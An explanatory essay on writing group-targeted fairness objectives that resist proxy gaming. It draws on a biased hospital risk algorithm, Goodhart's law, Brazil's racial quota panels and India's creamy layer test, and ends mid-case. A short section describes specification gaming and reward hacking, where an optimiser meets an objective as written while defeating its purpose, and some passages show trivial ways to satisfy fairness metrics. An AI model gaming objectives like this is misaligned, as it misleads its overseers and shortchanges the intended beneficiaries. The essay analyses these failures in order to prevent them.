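# Writing fairness objectives for AI that name a group and cannot be met through unintended proxies

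## What a group-targeted fairness objective is and how a proxy can satisfy it

A group-targeted fairness objective is a rule or formula that requires a decision system to secure some benefit, or some equality of results, for a named group. Examples include a law that reserves a fifth of university places for certain castes and a line of code that keeps a lender's approval rates for women and men within a few percentage points of each other. The intended beneficiaries, the people the objective is meant to help, may be only some of the named group or may include people outside it. A decision system relies on proxies, which are data that stand in for those people and their needs. Proxy gaming happens when a system or a person meets the written objective through a proxy in a way that defeats the objective's purpose, whether or not anyone intends it.

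### An algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known example of a proxy misdirecting help is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme of extra nursing and appointments for people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates at the time, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th.

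The algorithm did not receive race as an input. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and by that measure it treated Black and white patients about equally. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost 35,541 dollars on average and white patients 34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient generated about 1,801 dollars less spending a year, so accurate predictions of spending understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. The researchers attributed the spending gap to poorer access to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients.

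The study contains two before-and-after comparisons, and people often quote the larger one without its conditions. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. But the swap used race and the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not available to an algorithm when it makes its forecast. The other comparison uses models that the researchers trained. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1 per cent of patients in the top 3 per cent were Black; when it predicted chronic conditions, 26.7 per cent were. Changing the target made the model modestly worse at identifying high spenders, as the top group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending instead of 16.5. Doctors made the final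 enrolment decisions, but this made little difference. The patients they enrolled were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score from 48,772 to 7,758 (84 per cent). Later research has looked for ways to detect a biased target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for comparing candidate targets on a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, and reports that the method can identify the least biased one.

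The law has since moved in both directions. A 2024 federal rule forbids health providers to discriminate through decision tools, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* also requires them to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability. Such a search would have found the cost algorithm because it used age and sex, but nothing in its inputs would have pointed to race. A court vacated some of the 2024 rule's provisions in October 2025, but the others remain in force (Federal Register, 2026). In July 2026 the US health department, HHS, ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI, the statute against race discrimination in federally funded programmes (HHS, 2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that those rules had covered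 conduct with a discriminatory purpose and also conduct with only a discriminatory effect, which is the category that fits an algorithm that leaves race out and still shortchanges Black patients with no evident purpose of doing so.

### Four choices, and where proxies enter

The cost algorithm had no fairness objective. Suppose the hospital had added one requiring forecasts to be as accurate for Black patients as for white patients. The algorithm would have more or less met it, and the same sick people would still have gone without help. The objective leaves most of what matters unspecified. Anyone who writes a group-targeted objective makes four choices, whether or not they notice.

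A group-targeted fairness objective needs a way to identify who belongs to the group. In one study, researchers counted as Black every patient who had identified as Black in the hospital's records. Where no such record exists, or where people have a reason to misreport, a system uses a membership proxy, a feature such as surname, postcode or appearance, to infer who belongs.

Another question is which members of the group qualify. The programme was for patients with complex needs, and the hospital ranked them by predicted spending. Spending was a need proxy, meaning it stood in for disadvantage, as parental income does in a scholarship scheme. Ordinary checks do not reliably catch a bad need proxy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that spending would have passed a conventional test of validity, since hospitals measure it well and it tracks the use of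 care. A loose need proxy also allows capture, in which a small or better-off part of the group takes most of the benefit.

An objective that counts patients flagged, advertisements shown or contracts signed relies on a benefit proxy, a quantity that stands in for the good delivered. For example, a patient may score above the 97th percentile but never get a nurse's visit, or may get the visit but be no healthier for it.

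The last choice, which features the system may use, determines which of these proxies are available to it. Removing race from the cost algorithm did not reduce the racial gap, because the gap came from the target. In other settings, banning the group label makes a system more likely to use a membership proxy, because a system required to produce equal results for a group needs some way to identify its members.

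### Four measures of fairness

Computer scientists usually write fairness objectives as equations that compare groups. For example, suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. $Y=1$ means that an applicant would repay, and $D=1$ means that the lender approves the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved, would repay | 64 | 40 |
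| Approved, would default | 4 | 10 |
| Approved in total | 68 | 50 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=b)$$

The lender fails, with 68 per cent against 50. The formula does not contain $Y$, so it does not depend on who would repay. If the lender could predict repayment perfectly, it would approve 80 per cent against 50 and fail by more.

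The p-% rule relaxes parity. The disadvantaged group's rate must be at least $p$ per cent of the other group's:

$$\frac{P(D=1 \mid A=b)}{P(D=1 \mid A=a)} \geq \frac{p}{100}$$

American employment practice made $p=80$ familiar. In *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Stoyanovich and Wood reprint an example by Kusner and Loftus in which an employer that makes offers to 25 per cent of women must make them to at least 20 per cent of men. The lender's ratio is 50/68, about 74 per cent, so the lender fails this test too. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes demographic parity as a likely choice for courts, because selection rates recur in legal rules from the four-fifths rule of 1978 to New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021.

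Equal error rates, which the technical literature calls equalised odds, compare people whose true outcome is the same:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1$$

The lender scores perfectly on this measure. In each group, it approves 80 per cent of those who would repay (64 of 80 and 40 of 50) and 20 per cent of those who would default (4 of 20 and 10 of 50).

Calibration starts from the other end. For a score $R$, it requires that the same score carry the same expected outcome in both groups:

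$$E[Y \mid R=r, A=a] = E[Y \mid R=r, A=b]$$

If approval is treated as a two-valued score, the lender's score is not calibrated, because 94 per cent of approved applicants in group A would repay but only 80 per cent in group B would. The hospital algorithm was nearly calibrated when $Y$ was spending but far from calibrated when $Y$ was illness. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* defines an unbiased health algorithm as one under which patients with the same score have the same basic needs. This is calibration with basic needs already chosen as $Y$, and the problem with the hospital algorithm was entirely its choice of $Y$.

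No lender could meet all of these criteria when groups differ in how often $Y=1$, so whoever writes the objective has to choose among them. In that case, a calibrated predictor that makes any mistakes cannot also have equal error rates, and demographic parity is compatible with equal error rates only if decisions are unrelated to $Y$.

Whichever measure they pick, there are easy ways to meet it. To pass the 80 per cent rule, the lender needs 55 approvals in group B, five more than it has. Of the 50 applicants in that group without a loan, ten would repay. If the lender picks five of the 50 at random, it should expect one to repay and four to default, which harms those four. It could also make five trivially small loans, because the formula ignores loan amounts. Or it could refuse six more people in group A, reducing that group's approvals to 62, and pass at just over 80 per cent without lending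 anything more to group B.

An optimiser can find less obvious ways to satisfy a fairness objective. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives the best decision rule for a decision-maker who must equalise predictive values, meaning the share of favourable decisions that turn out well in each group. When a court decides whom to release before trial, the best rule can be to release the defendants in one group who are most likely to reoffend. The constraint applies to the average outcome among the people released in each group, and releasing high-risk defendants is one way to lower that average.

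### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these examples comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that this version combines, and all four matter for groups.

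The regressional kind arises from selection alone. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest proxy values also selects for large errors. In the simplest model, the error is random noise that affects everyone alike. In the hospital, the average error differed between races by about $1,801, so selecting the highest values systematically passed over one group.

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches a range where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. A test of parental income might rank ordinary wage-earners well but misrank families that report almost no income, because some of them live on assets. Causal failure occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without advancing the goal. If a hospital ordered needless scans for its Black patients, their predicted costs would rise and they would move up the queue, but nobody would be healthier.

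The adversarial kind involves other people with aims of their own. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and residents began to breed them. *Building less-flawed metrics* credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with describing this behaviour before Goodhart did. Not every response to a published rule is gaming. An applicant who studies harder because a scheme rewards grades improves both the measure and the goal, and *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) treats distinguishing such improvement from gaming as a problem that needs its own measurements.

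In machine learning, specification gaming is when the optimising system itself exploits the objective, scoring well on it as written but failing at what the designers wanted. Researchers who train systems by reward call it reward hacking. The lender's five tiny loans would qualify. The cost algorithm is a less clear example, because it did what its designers asked and the mistake was in the request.

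### Are fairness measures a special case?

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that fairness measures are particularly sensitive to Goodhart's law. Training a model under a fairness constraint assumes that the measure will still reflect fairness well once it becomes the constraint, and they think that assumption usually fails.

The argument follows a person through five stages: innate potential, the abilities or condition the person develops, the recorded data, the model's prediction, and what the prediction does for that person. Differences between groups can arise at every step. Unequal upbringing can keep people from developing their potential, and biased measurement can misrepresent the abilities they have. A model may predict less well for one group, and the same decision may benefit some people more than others. A measure such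 as demographic parity matches a fair result only under particular assumptions about which of these happened, and we can't test those assumptions from the data alone. An optimiser working under the constraint closes the gap in whatever way loses the least accuracy, regardless of where the gap came from.

One example is a disease whose preventive treatment has severe side effects. If one group falls ill more often because its members live where good food is hard to get, equal treatment rates would mean treating fewer people in that group than its illness rate warrants. If both groups are equally ill but one shows fewer symptoms, equal rates would mean treating extra members of that group without evidence of which ones have the disease, so some would suffer the side effects needlessly. In hiring, if biased managers have marked down every member of a group by roughly the same amount, lowering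 that group's cut-off by that amount undoes the damage. The fairness equation is the same in all three cases.

Equalising error rates can also lead to levelling down. Moving a group's cut-off cannot make a model more accurate about that group, so where the model predicts worse for one group, the standard method reaches equality by adding randomness to decisions about the other. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) finds that in an extreme case, with exact data on one group and noisy data on the other, the only rules that satisfy the constraint are those that ignore the data altogether.

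This is a convincing case that fairness measures are vulnerable, even though the examples are stylised and cover only the immediate effects of a decision. The claim that they are more vulnerable than other measures is harder to accept as it stands, because Weerts and colleagues do not compare them with any others, and exam scores and GDP also reduce a disputed idea to a number. A better reason to think group measures are unusual is that they constrain totals and averages over a group. A system can therefore satisfy them by favouring whichever members are easiest to favour, and those are seldom the members the measure was meant to help.

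*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a system pursues a proxy. Proxies are useful when the true goal is too complicated to measure, so the claim that maximising one does harm needs an argument. Neth starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all the features, the proxy depends on only some, and limited resources force trade-offs. A process that settles at the proxy's maximum therefore drives every feature the proxy omits to its lowest value. If one were still above that value, the optimiser could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy counts, and score higher.

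Whether that is bad depends on more than the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the loss becomes arbitrarily large, provided the floors are low enough. Neth objects that actual floors may not be that low, and that the condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable state keeps at least one unmentioned feature above its floor, so maximising the proxy never gives the best result. Under Actual Balance, some unmentioned feature is above its floor today, and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state, so maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing.

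Suppose the true value is $x+y$, where neither $x$ nor $y$ can be negative and limited resources require $2^x+2^y \leq 20$. The highest possible value is about 6.64, reached when $x$ and $y$ are each about 3.32. A system told to maximise $x$ alone ends at roughly $x=4.25$ and $y=0$, for a value of 4.25. Someone who started with 3 of each drops from 6 to 4.25, while someone who started with 2 of each gains slightly, from 4 to 4.25, but still ends far below the maximum.

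If $x$ is the number of places a group receives and $y$ is how much each place is worth, the model implies that drafters should either include everything they care about in the objective or put a floor under it, because in the model a floor stops the decline of anything the objective omits. A group that starts with very little may also gain from a crude target for a while, which perhaps explains why such targets still have defenders. Neth's other remedies, such as changing the proxy over time or stopping when things get worse, depend on somebody noticing that true value has begun to fall, but the proxy was used because true value is hard to measure. The results also concern only the long run, and the model leaves out strategic actors, such as people who falsely claim membership in the group or set up a company to collect the benefit.

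Courts in India, Brazil and the United States have spent decades on rules that secure university places, public jobs or contracts for named groups. Their records describe how each rule defined its group, how people met the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose, and what judges or legislators changed in response. Sometimes a later case shows how well the change worked. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives some theoretical support for reading these records alongside machine learning, because it argues that the main difficulties of optimising a proxy in AI also arise in competitive human systems. The comparison is imperfect because courts hear only about gaming that somebody noticed and could afford to contest, and because an applicant tries one or two ways into a quota while an optimiser can try thousands.

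## Who counts as a member: Brazil's racial quota panels

Brazil reserves university places and government jobs for Black people, and for two decades its universities, ministries and courts have argued about how to tell who is Black. The legal definition covers two census categories, *preto* (black) and *pardo* (brown or mixed). In the 2022 census, about 10 per cent of Brazilians chose *preto* and 45 per cent chose *pardo*. *Pardo* has no clear boundary. A fair-skinned person with one Black grandparent can honestly choose it, and so can someone whom security guards follow around shops because of how they look.

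### From self-declaration to panels

In 2004 the University of Brasília became the first federal university with a racial quota, setting aside 20 per cent of the places in each department for applicants who identified as Black. Times Higher Education reported that the university photographed these applicants and a commission decided from the pictures who qualified. Most other quota schemes began with self-declaration alone. A 2012 statute extended quotas to all federal universities. Two years later the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 12.990, de 9 de junho de 2014* (2014) reserved 20 per cent of federal public-service posts for people who declared themselves *preto* or *pardo* when they applied. Candidates could lose the post for a false declaration, but the law set out no procedure for establishing that a declaration was false.

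Ticking a box is easy, and a reserved place can lead to a medical degree or a job for life. Student groups began to complain about classmates in reserved places whom nobody saw as Black. People do change their answers when something depends on them. Rich (2013), in *Affirmative Action in the Era of Elective Race*, cites research on American law students who gave their race as "other" on the entrance test. Most were multiracial white students who called themselves white once admissions were over. Changing an answer in this way isn't necessarily lying, which is part of the difficulty.

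In 2018 a federal ordinance set rules for the panels that check candidates' racial declarations in public-service exams. Brazilians call these panels heteroidentification commissions, because people other than the candidate do the identifying. The current law, *Lei nº 15.142, de 3 de junho de 2025* (Presidência da República, 2025), raised the share of reserved posts to 30 per cent and made it compulsory to confirm declarations. *Decreto nº 12.536, de 27 de junho de 2025* (Presidência da República, 2025) normally reserves 25 per cent of posts for Black candidates, 3 per cent for Indigenous candidates and 2 per cent for *quilombolas*, members of communities that trace their origins to people who resisted slavery.

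A panel has five members, who must have taken a course on racial equality and racism. It must be mixed in gender and colour and, where possible, in regional origin. The members decide by majority, judging only the candidate's appearance on the day. The decree rules out evidence of ancestry and any medical, dermatological, genetic or anthropological report. A rejected candidate can appeal to a second panel of three different people, who apply the same test. The candidate's own declaration prevails if neither panel was unanimous against it.

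A rejected candidate can stay in the general competition if their marks are high enough. Fraud has its own procedure, and a candidate found to have acted in bad faith can lose the job and be referred to prosecutors. Treating rejection and fraud separately seems right, because many people near the edge of *pardo* could be rejected without having lied.

### What the Supreme Federal Court required

Brazil's highest court has ruled on both kinds of quota. In 2012 it upheld the University of Brasília's system in ADPF 186, a case that a political party brought against the university. *Brazilian Supreme Court OKs Affirmative Action at the University of Brasilia* (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2012) reports the vote as 10 to 0. Justice Ricardo Lewandowski, who wrote the leading opinion, accepted self-identification, identification by others, or a mixture of the two, provided the method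 respected candidates' dignity.

The court upheld the public-service law in 2017 in *ADC 41 / DF*, after lower courts disagreed about whether it was constitutional. It allowed panels as a supplement to self-declaration, provided the panels respect human dignity and let candidates answer the case against them and defend themselves fully.

The 2014 law applied only to exams offering at least three posts, so an agency could avoid the quota by splitting its vacancies into small lots. The same ruling forbade agencies to divide posts by speciality to do this. The 2025 law lowered the threshold to two, and its decree directs agencies to group posts in one notice. The law also does not count Black candidates who win ordinary places on their marks towards the reserve. Otherwise an agency could fill its quota with people it would have hired anyway.

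The court largely left it to others to judge whether individual decisions were accurate. In a 2025 ruling, it treated disputes about a panel's criteria and reasons as questions of fact, which depend on the terms of each exam.

Two cases in 2026 concerned states' power to restrict racial quotas and did not change how panels decide who is Black. In April the court formed a majority against a Santa Catarina law that banned racial quotas in universities (Correio Braziliense, *STF decide que lei de SC contra cota racial é ilegal*, 2026). The resulting thesis holds that such bans are unconstitutional, especially when a legislature ends quotas without first assessing their effects (TRF6, *Informativo N. 065/2026*, 2026). In November a majority voted to strike down a Paraíba law that limited racial quotas to state-school pupils from households with at most one and a half minimum wages per person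 (Carvalho, *Toffoli muda voto e STF tem maioria para derrubar lei que restringe*, 2026).

### How often panels get it wrong

In 2007 Alan and Alex Teixeira da Cunha, identical twins, applied to the University of Brasília under the quota. Separate boards looked at their photographs and decided that one was Black and the other white, The Chronicle of Higher Education recounted. The university accepted the second twin on appeal, and from 2008 it used interviews instead of photographs. Showing identical twins to separate boards is nearly the same as showing both boards one person, so the case is good evidence that the boards' standards were loose, though it involves only one pair.

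Panels have also disagreed about the same person. Correio Braziliense (2026) describes a candidate whom panels accepted on appearance for two public-service exams and another panel later rejected. The candidate also had a military certificate that gave their colour as *pardo*. They lost in court at first instance. On appeal, three judges favoured the candidate 2 to 1, but two more judges joined and the final vote was 3 to 2 against. The candidate's lawyer has followed more than 200 rejected people since 2018. The Brazilian Report found that Alisson dos Santos Rodrigues, the first in his family to win a place at a public university, travelled five hours to the University of São Paulo for his first day of medical school and learned that a committee had cancelled his enrolment.

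Cases like these can't give an error rate, because people whom a panel wrongly accepts have no reason to complain. Application numbers at the University of Brasília (UnB) offer a rough check on whether verification discourages applicants. *Análise do sistema de cotas para negros da Universidade de Brasília* (2014) counts 26,802 quota applicants from late 2004 to late 2007, when UnB used photographs, and 37,881 from 2008 to early 2013, when it used interviews. With two intakes a year, the average fell by a tenth, from about 3,830 per intake to 3,440. Interviews may have put off some people with weak claims, but they may also have put off Black applicants who disliked the idea of being interviewed. A new quota for state-school pupils, introduced in the last of those intakes, could also have affected the total. The totals do not show whether the people admitted changed.

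The voting rule matters a great deal. Brazil's unified national exam for federal jobs needed only a majority of the panel to reject someone in 2024 but required unanimity in 2025, a lawyer for rejected candidates told Lavocat (2026), in *O impasse da heteroidentificação*. The decree's majority rule still stands for other exams, since it allows the national exam to make exceptions. Suppose each panel member misjudges one candidate in five, independently of the others. If $q$ is the chance that a member votes against a given candidate, a majority of five rejects that candidate with probability

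$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

For an eligible candidate $q=0.2$, and for an ineligible one $q=0.8$. The last row below assumes that everyone rejected by the first panel appeals.

| Rule for rejecting a candidate | Eligible candidates rejected | Ineligible candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five, no appeal | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| All five, no appeal | 0.03% | 32.8% |
| The 2025 decree, with appeal | 0.05% | 60.8% |

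Requiring a unanimous vote to reject a candidate almost eliminates wrongful rejections but lets through two-thirds of ineligible candidates. The decree's two-stage rule protects eligible candidates nearly as well and catches almost twice as many ineligible ones. Actual panels will protect eligible candidates less well than this, because members see the same face in the same light and may share the same mistaken idea of what a Black person looks like.

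A high rejection rate is also weak evidence of fraud. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are eligible, the simple majority rule rejects about 94 of the 100 ineligible candidates and 52 of the eligible ones. More than a third of the rejections are mistakes, and some of the ineligible candidates who were rejected will have believed what they declared.

### The Boston firefighters

A dispute in Boston shows the trouble with inventing a membership test after people have been hired. In 1974 a federal court ordered the city's fire department to prefer minority applicants because it had been using a discriminatory exam to hire. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the share of firefighters who were Black or Hispanic rose from 1 per cent in 1974 to 21 per cent in 1989. Paul and Philip Malone, fair-skinned twins, had applied as white and failed the entrance exam. They learned that the standard was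 easier for Black applicants, applied again as Black in 1977, and were hired. They based their claim on a family story about a Black great-grandmother. The department suspended them in 1988 and later dismissed them.

The hearing officer asked whether the brothers looked Black, whether documents showed that they were, and whether they had presented themselves as Black in their community. She would also have ruled for them if they had honestly believed they were Black. They failed every test, and in *Malone v. Haley* (1989) a justice of the state's highest court upheld the dismissals. The state then investigated 13 firefighters who had claimed minority status and concluded that six had lied.

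Rich objects that the department had no written standard when the brothers applied, and that the hearing officer did not explain how her tests followed from the programme's purpose. Rich still thinks the tests suited that purpose, because they identified people whom others would recognise as Black and whom the department was therefore likely to have excluded. The allowance for honest belief is harder to justify on that ground, because a private belief about a great-grandmother would not have kept anyone out of the fire department.

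### Four tests of membership

Brazil and Boston together tried four kinds of evidence, each of which can serve as a proxy for membership. The entries in the last column depend on whom the programme is for. The programme is assumed to be a remedy for discrimination by employers and strangers, except in the last row, where the remedy is for a community.

| Test | What it measures | Who can fake it | Whom it wrongly excludes |
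|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How someone describes themselves on a form | Anyone | People whom others treat as Black but who leave the box blank |
| Appearance | How strangers see someone that day | People near the boundary who tan or restyle their hair | People whom employers treat as Black but a panel does not |
| Ancestry | Descent | People with a family legend or false papers | Adopted people and families without records |
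| Community recognition | Whether members accept someone as one of them | Friends of whoever signs the letter | People who moved away or fell out with the leaders |

Self-report can exclude people who belong to the group. Rich cites a New York case in which a court let an employer refuse benefits to Latino workers who had not identified as Latino on its forms. Bernstein (2021), in *The Modern American Law of Race*, points out that American agencies and courts have their own rules about who belongs to a race and how to prove it, though many Americans assume that race is officially a matter of self-identification. Some of those rules depend on ancestry, and one business owner has tried to qualify with a DNA test. In Brazil, a large part of the white population has African ancestry after centuries of mixing, so an ancestry test would admit many people who have never suffered for having it.

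The argument for judging by appearance is that racism in Brazil depends mostly on how people look. Dione Moura, a member of the University of Brasília's commission, said that how people are perceived "when they walk into a restaurant or apply for a job" leads to racism. A light-skinned man with a Black grandfather does not usually face that treatment. The decree uses other tests for groups whose membership does not depend on appearance. Indigenous candidates can bring a document signed by three members of their people. *Quilombola* candidates need a declaration from three community leaders and official certification of the community. On each group's panel, most members belong to that group.

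Appearance panels can harm candidates' dignity. Helena Oliveira, a 56-year-old social worker whom the 2024 exam's panel rejected, told Lavocat that no prejudice she had faced was as cruel as having to prove who she was. Her lawyer says candidates stood before the panel for a few seconds while its members recorded their votes. Federal prosecutors and public defenders examined the exam's procedure in *Nota Técnica Conjunta PFDC-MPF/DPU-DNDH Nº 1/2025* (2025).

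The charge of arbitrariness is more fundamental. Izabela Jamar, a specialist in discrimination law whom Lavocat also interviewed, says that panels must judge by socially perceived features and must not rely on personal impressions or stereotypes. It's hard to see how five people could judge perceived features without some reliance on impressions or stereotypes. *Administering Identity* (Ford, 1994) describes race as largely a social construct with little scientific basis, so there may be no fact beyond social perception for a panel to get right. But if the question is how strangers see someone, a panel can be wrong, and its errors can be measured. An agency could show recordings of a random sample of consenting candidates to a few hundred members of the public and compare their answers with the panel's. It could also send some candidates to a second panel that does not know the first result,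 to measure how often the twins problem occurs.

### What the objective has to specify

Anyone writing a group-targeted fairness objective should therefore state the wrong it is meant to remedy before choosing a membership test. Appearance is a suitable test if the wrong is discrimination by strangers. If the wrong is the loss of a community's land, recognition by that community is a better guide. If it is the wealth that slavery denied to later generations, there is a case for using ancestry despite the missing records.

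The objective also needs limits on how many eligible people the test may reject and how many ineligible people it may accept, with separate limits for people near the boundary, where most mistakes will fall. Someone other than the institution that reports the result should check the error figures. Rich notes that employers who want to look diverse gain from accepting even weak claims, because each one adds to the count without the employer having to recruit people who face more discrimination. A system that scores itself on the number of beneficiaries can raise its score the same way, and if it estimates race statistically, there may be no panel to check its estimates.

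When the eligible group is small, even a low error rate can give many of its reserved places to outsiders. Suppose 1,000 eligible people and 10,000 others apply for 500 reserved places, and the eligibility test accepts everyone eligible but also 5 per cent of the others. That lets in 500 outsiders, a third of the pool. If places are filled by marks and the outsiders have the highest, they take all 500, and the quota is still recorded as full.

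## Excluding the better-off: India's creamy layer test

A quota can fail even when every place goes to a member of the group. If marks decide who gets the reserved places, those places will tend to go to members with educated parents and good schools, who may need the help least. Since 1993, India has had a test meant to prevent this in one of its largest quotas. In 2026 its Supreme Court had to decide whether a parent's salary can show that a family no longer needs a reserved place.

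Indians call these quotas reservations. They apply to government jobs and places in higher education, and serve three main categories. The Scheduled Castes are communities that higher castes treated as untouchable, and many of their members call themselves Dalits. The Scheduled Tribes are indigenous communities. The Other Backward Classes, or OBCs, are a larger, more loosely defined category of castes and communities that had low social status and little education but mostly did not face untouchability.

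The central government's OBC quota was based on the work of the Mandal Commission, an official inquiry that began in 1979. The commission estimated, partly from the 1931 census, that OBCs made up about 52 per cent of the population. It recommended reserving 27 per cent of posts for them, which brought the total to 49.5 per cent when added to the quotas for Scheduled Castes and Tribes. The government adopted the 27 per cent quota for its own posts in 1990. Widespread protests followed, and opponents challenged the quota in the Supreme Court.

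### Why the court wanted the creamy layer out

Nine judges decided the challenge in *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992). They upheld the quota but ruled that total reservations should not normally exceed 50 per cent and that the government must exclude the "creamy layer", the socially advanced members of the backward classes. The government had four months to write the criteria. Supreme Court Observer's *Determination of Creamy Layer for PSU Employees* (2026) reproduces a later judgment that quotes the reasoning.

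Justice Sahai, who agreed with the majority, argued that a group can be backward even if some of its members have gained status or wealth. He said those members should lose the benefit so that a few people do not monopolise the reserved posts. A commission in the state of Kerala had already found that only the rich in certain communities were benefiting from reservations there, and in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld the income ceiling that the state introduced in response.

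The court also argued that equality requires excluding the better-off. A senior official's daughter already competes on level terms with candidates from higher castes, so giving her a preference over them treats equals unequally. She would also usually beat a farm labourer's son if they were put in the same pool, so the two should not be treated as equals. Applying this argument requires a way to tell who has advanced. The court regarded backwardness as mainly social and ruled out reservations on purely economic grounds, so a family's money could be evidence of advancement but not its definition.

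### The test in the 1993 memorandum

An expert committee drew up the criteria, and the government issued them in an office memorandum in September 1993. Lok Sabha's *Reservation for OBCS In Civil Services* (1995), a minister's written answer in the lower house of parliament, includes the full schedule of criteria. An official applying the schedule first looks at what the candidate's parents do or own. Government posts fall into four groups, from A at the top to D at the bottom.

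| Parents' position | When the child loses the OBC quota |
|---|---|
| President, senior judge or similar office | Always |
| Group A official | If either parent entered government service at this level |
| Group B official | If both parents entered at this level, or only the father did and he reached Group A by the age of 40 |
| Group C or D employee, such as a clerk or driver | Never because of the post |
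| Armed forces | If either parent is a colonel or above |
| Owner of irrigated farmland | If the family's holding is at least 85 per cent of the legal maximum |
| Professional or business owner | If the family fails the income and wealth test |
| Employee of a state-owned or private firm | As for an equivalent government post, once officials have decided which posts are equivalent; until then, if the family fails the income and wealth test |

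The table leaves out some exceptions, such as those for officials who die in service. A family fails the income and wealth test if, for three years in a row, its gross income reaches a set limit or its wealth exceeds the exemption in the wealth tax. The test also applies to families who pass the tests for posts and land but have money from other sources. Under an explanatory note, "income from salaries or agricultural land shall not be clubbed", meaning officials must not add it to the family's other income. Leaving out this income makes sense if the earlier steps have worked, because the official has already considered the salaried parent's post and the farmer's land.

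The income limit began at 100,000 rupees a year. The schedule called for a revision every three years, but the first increase, to 250,000, came only in 2004. The Department of Personnel & Training (2008) raised the limit to 450,000. In 2011 the NCBC, the national commission for backward classes, proposed 1.2 million rupees in the largest cities and 900,000 elsewhere. The government chose 600,000 in 2013, and by 2017 the limit was 800,000, where it remained in 2026. A limit fixed in rupees gets stricter as prices and wages rise, so it excludes families whose social position has not changed.

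### A letter that counted salaries

The problem came from the last row of the table. India has many state-owned companies, banks and universities, each with its own grades, and for years the government did not decide which of their posts matched Group A or Group B. Officials had to use the income and wealth test instead, which did not count salaries, the only income most of these families had.

In October 2004 the Department of Personnel & Training sent the states a letter of guidance, *Clarifications regarding creamy layer amongst OBCs*. Paragraph 10 repeated that salaries do not count in the income test. But under paragraph 9, if nobody had matched a parent's post to a government grade, officials were to compare the parents' salaries and their other income separately with the income limit, and exclude the child if either was too high.

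The test compared salary and other income with the limit separately, so it could exclude a family while one with a higher total income stayed eligible. With the limit at 250,000 rupees, a family with 240,000 in salary and 240,000 in rental income kept its place in the quota, while a family with 260,000 in salary and no other income lost it.

The effect on people in similar jobs was more serious. Suppose Meena's mother joined a government office as a Group C clerk 25 years ago, and Arjun's mother became a clerk the same year at a finance company owned by a state government. They do much the same work. Yearly increments have brought each of their salaries to 850,000 rupees, which is over the 800,000 limit, and neither family has any other income.

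Meena's and Arjun's mothers both earn 850,000 rupees, but that salary, used as a proxy for need, disqualifies only Arjun. An official who checks Meena's claim finds that her mother's post does not exclude Meena. The official then leaves out the salary, counts the family's income as zero, and lets Meena use the quota. Nobody has graded Arjun's mother's post, so under paragraph 9 the official compares her salary with the limit and turns Arjun away.

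### *Union of India v. Rohith Nathan*

Several real candidates were in or near Arjun's position. All had passed the Civil Services Examination, the national exam for the most senior government careers. A candidate's rank and quota status determine which service they enter. Rohith Nathan came 174th in the 2012 exam. Because his father earned more than the limit at HCL Technologies, a private company, officials treated him as a general candidate and assigned him to the police service. With OBC status, he could have claimed a reserved post in the foreign service, which he preferred. G. Babu, who came 629th the following year, was the son of a senior executive engineer at a state-owned mining company.

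Ibson Shah's case is the closest to Arjun's. Both of his parents started in Group C posts, his father, who died in 2012, as a clerk in the Kerala government and his mother as a junior assistant at a state-owned finance company. His mother earned more than the limit at the time, 600,000 rupees a year, so officials placed him in the creamy layer. Kerala later issued an order matching the posts in her company to government grades. The central government objected that the order came after applications for the 2017 exam had closed.

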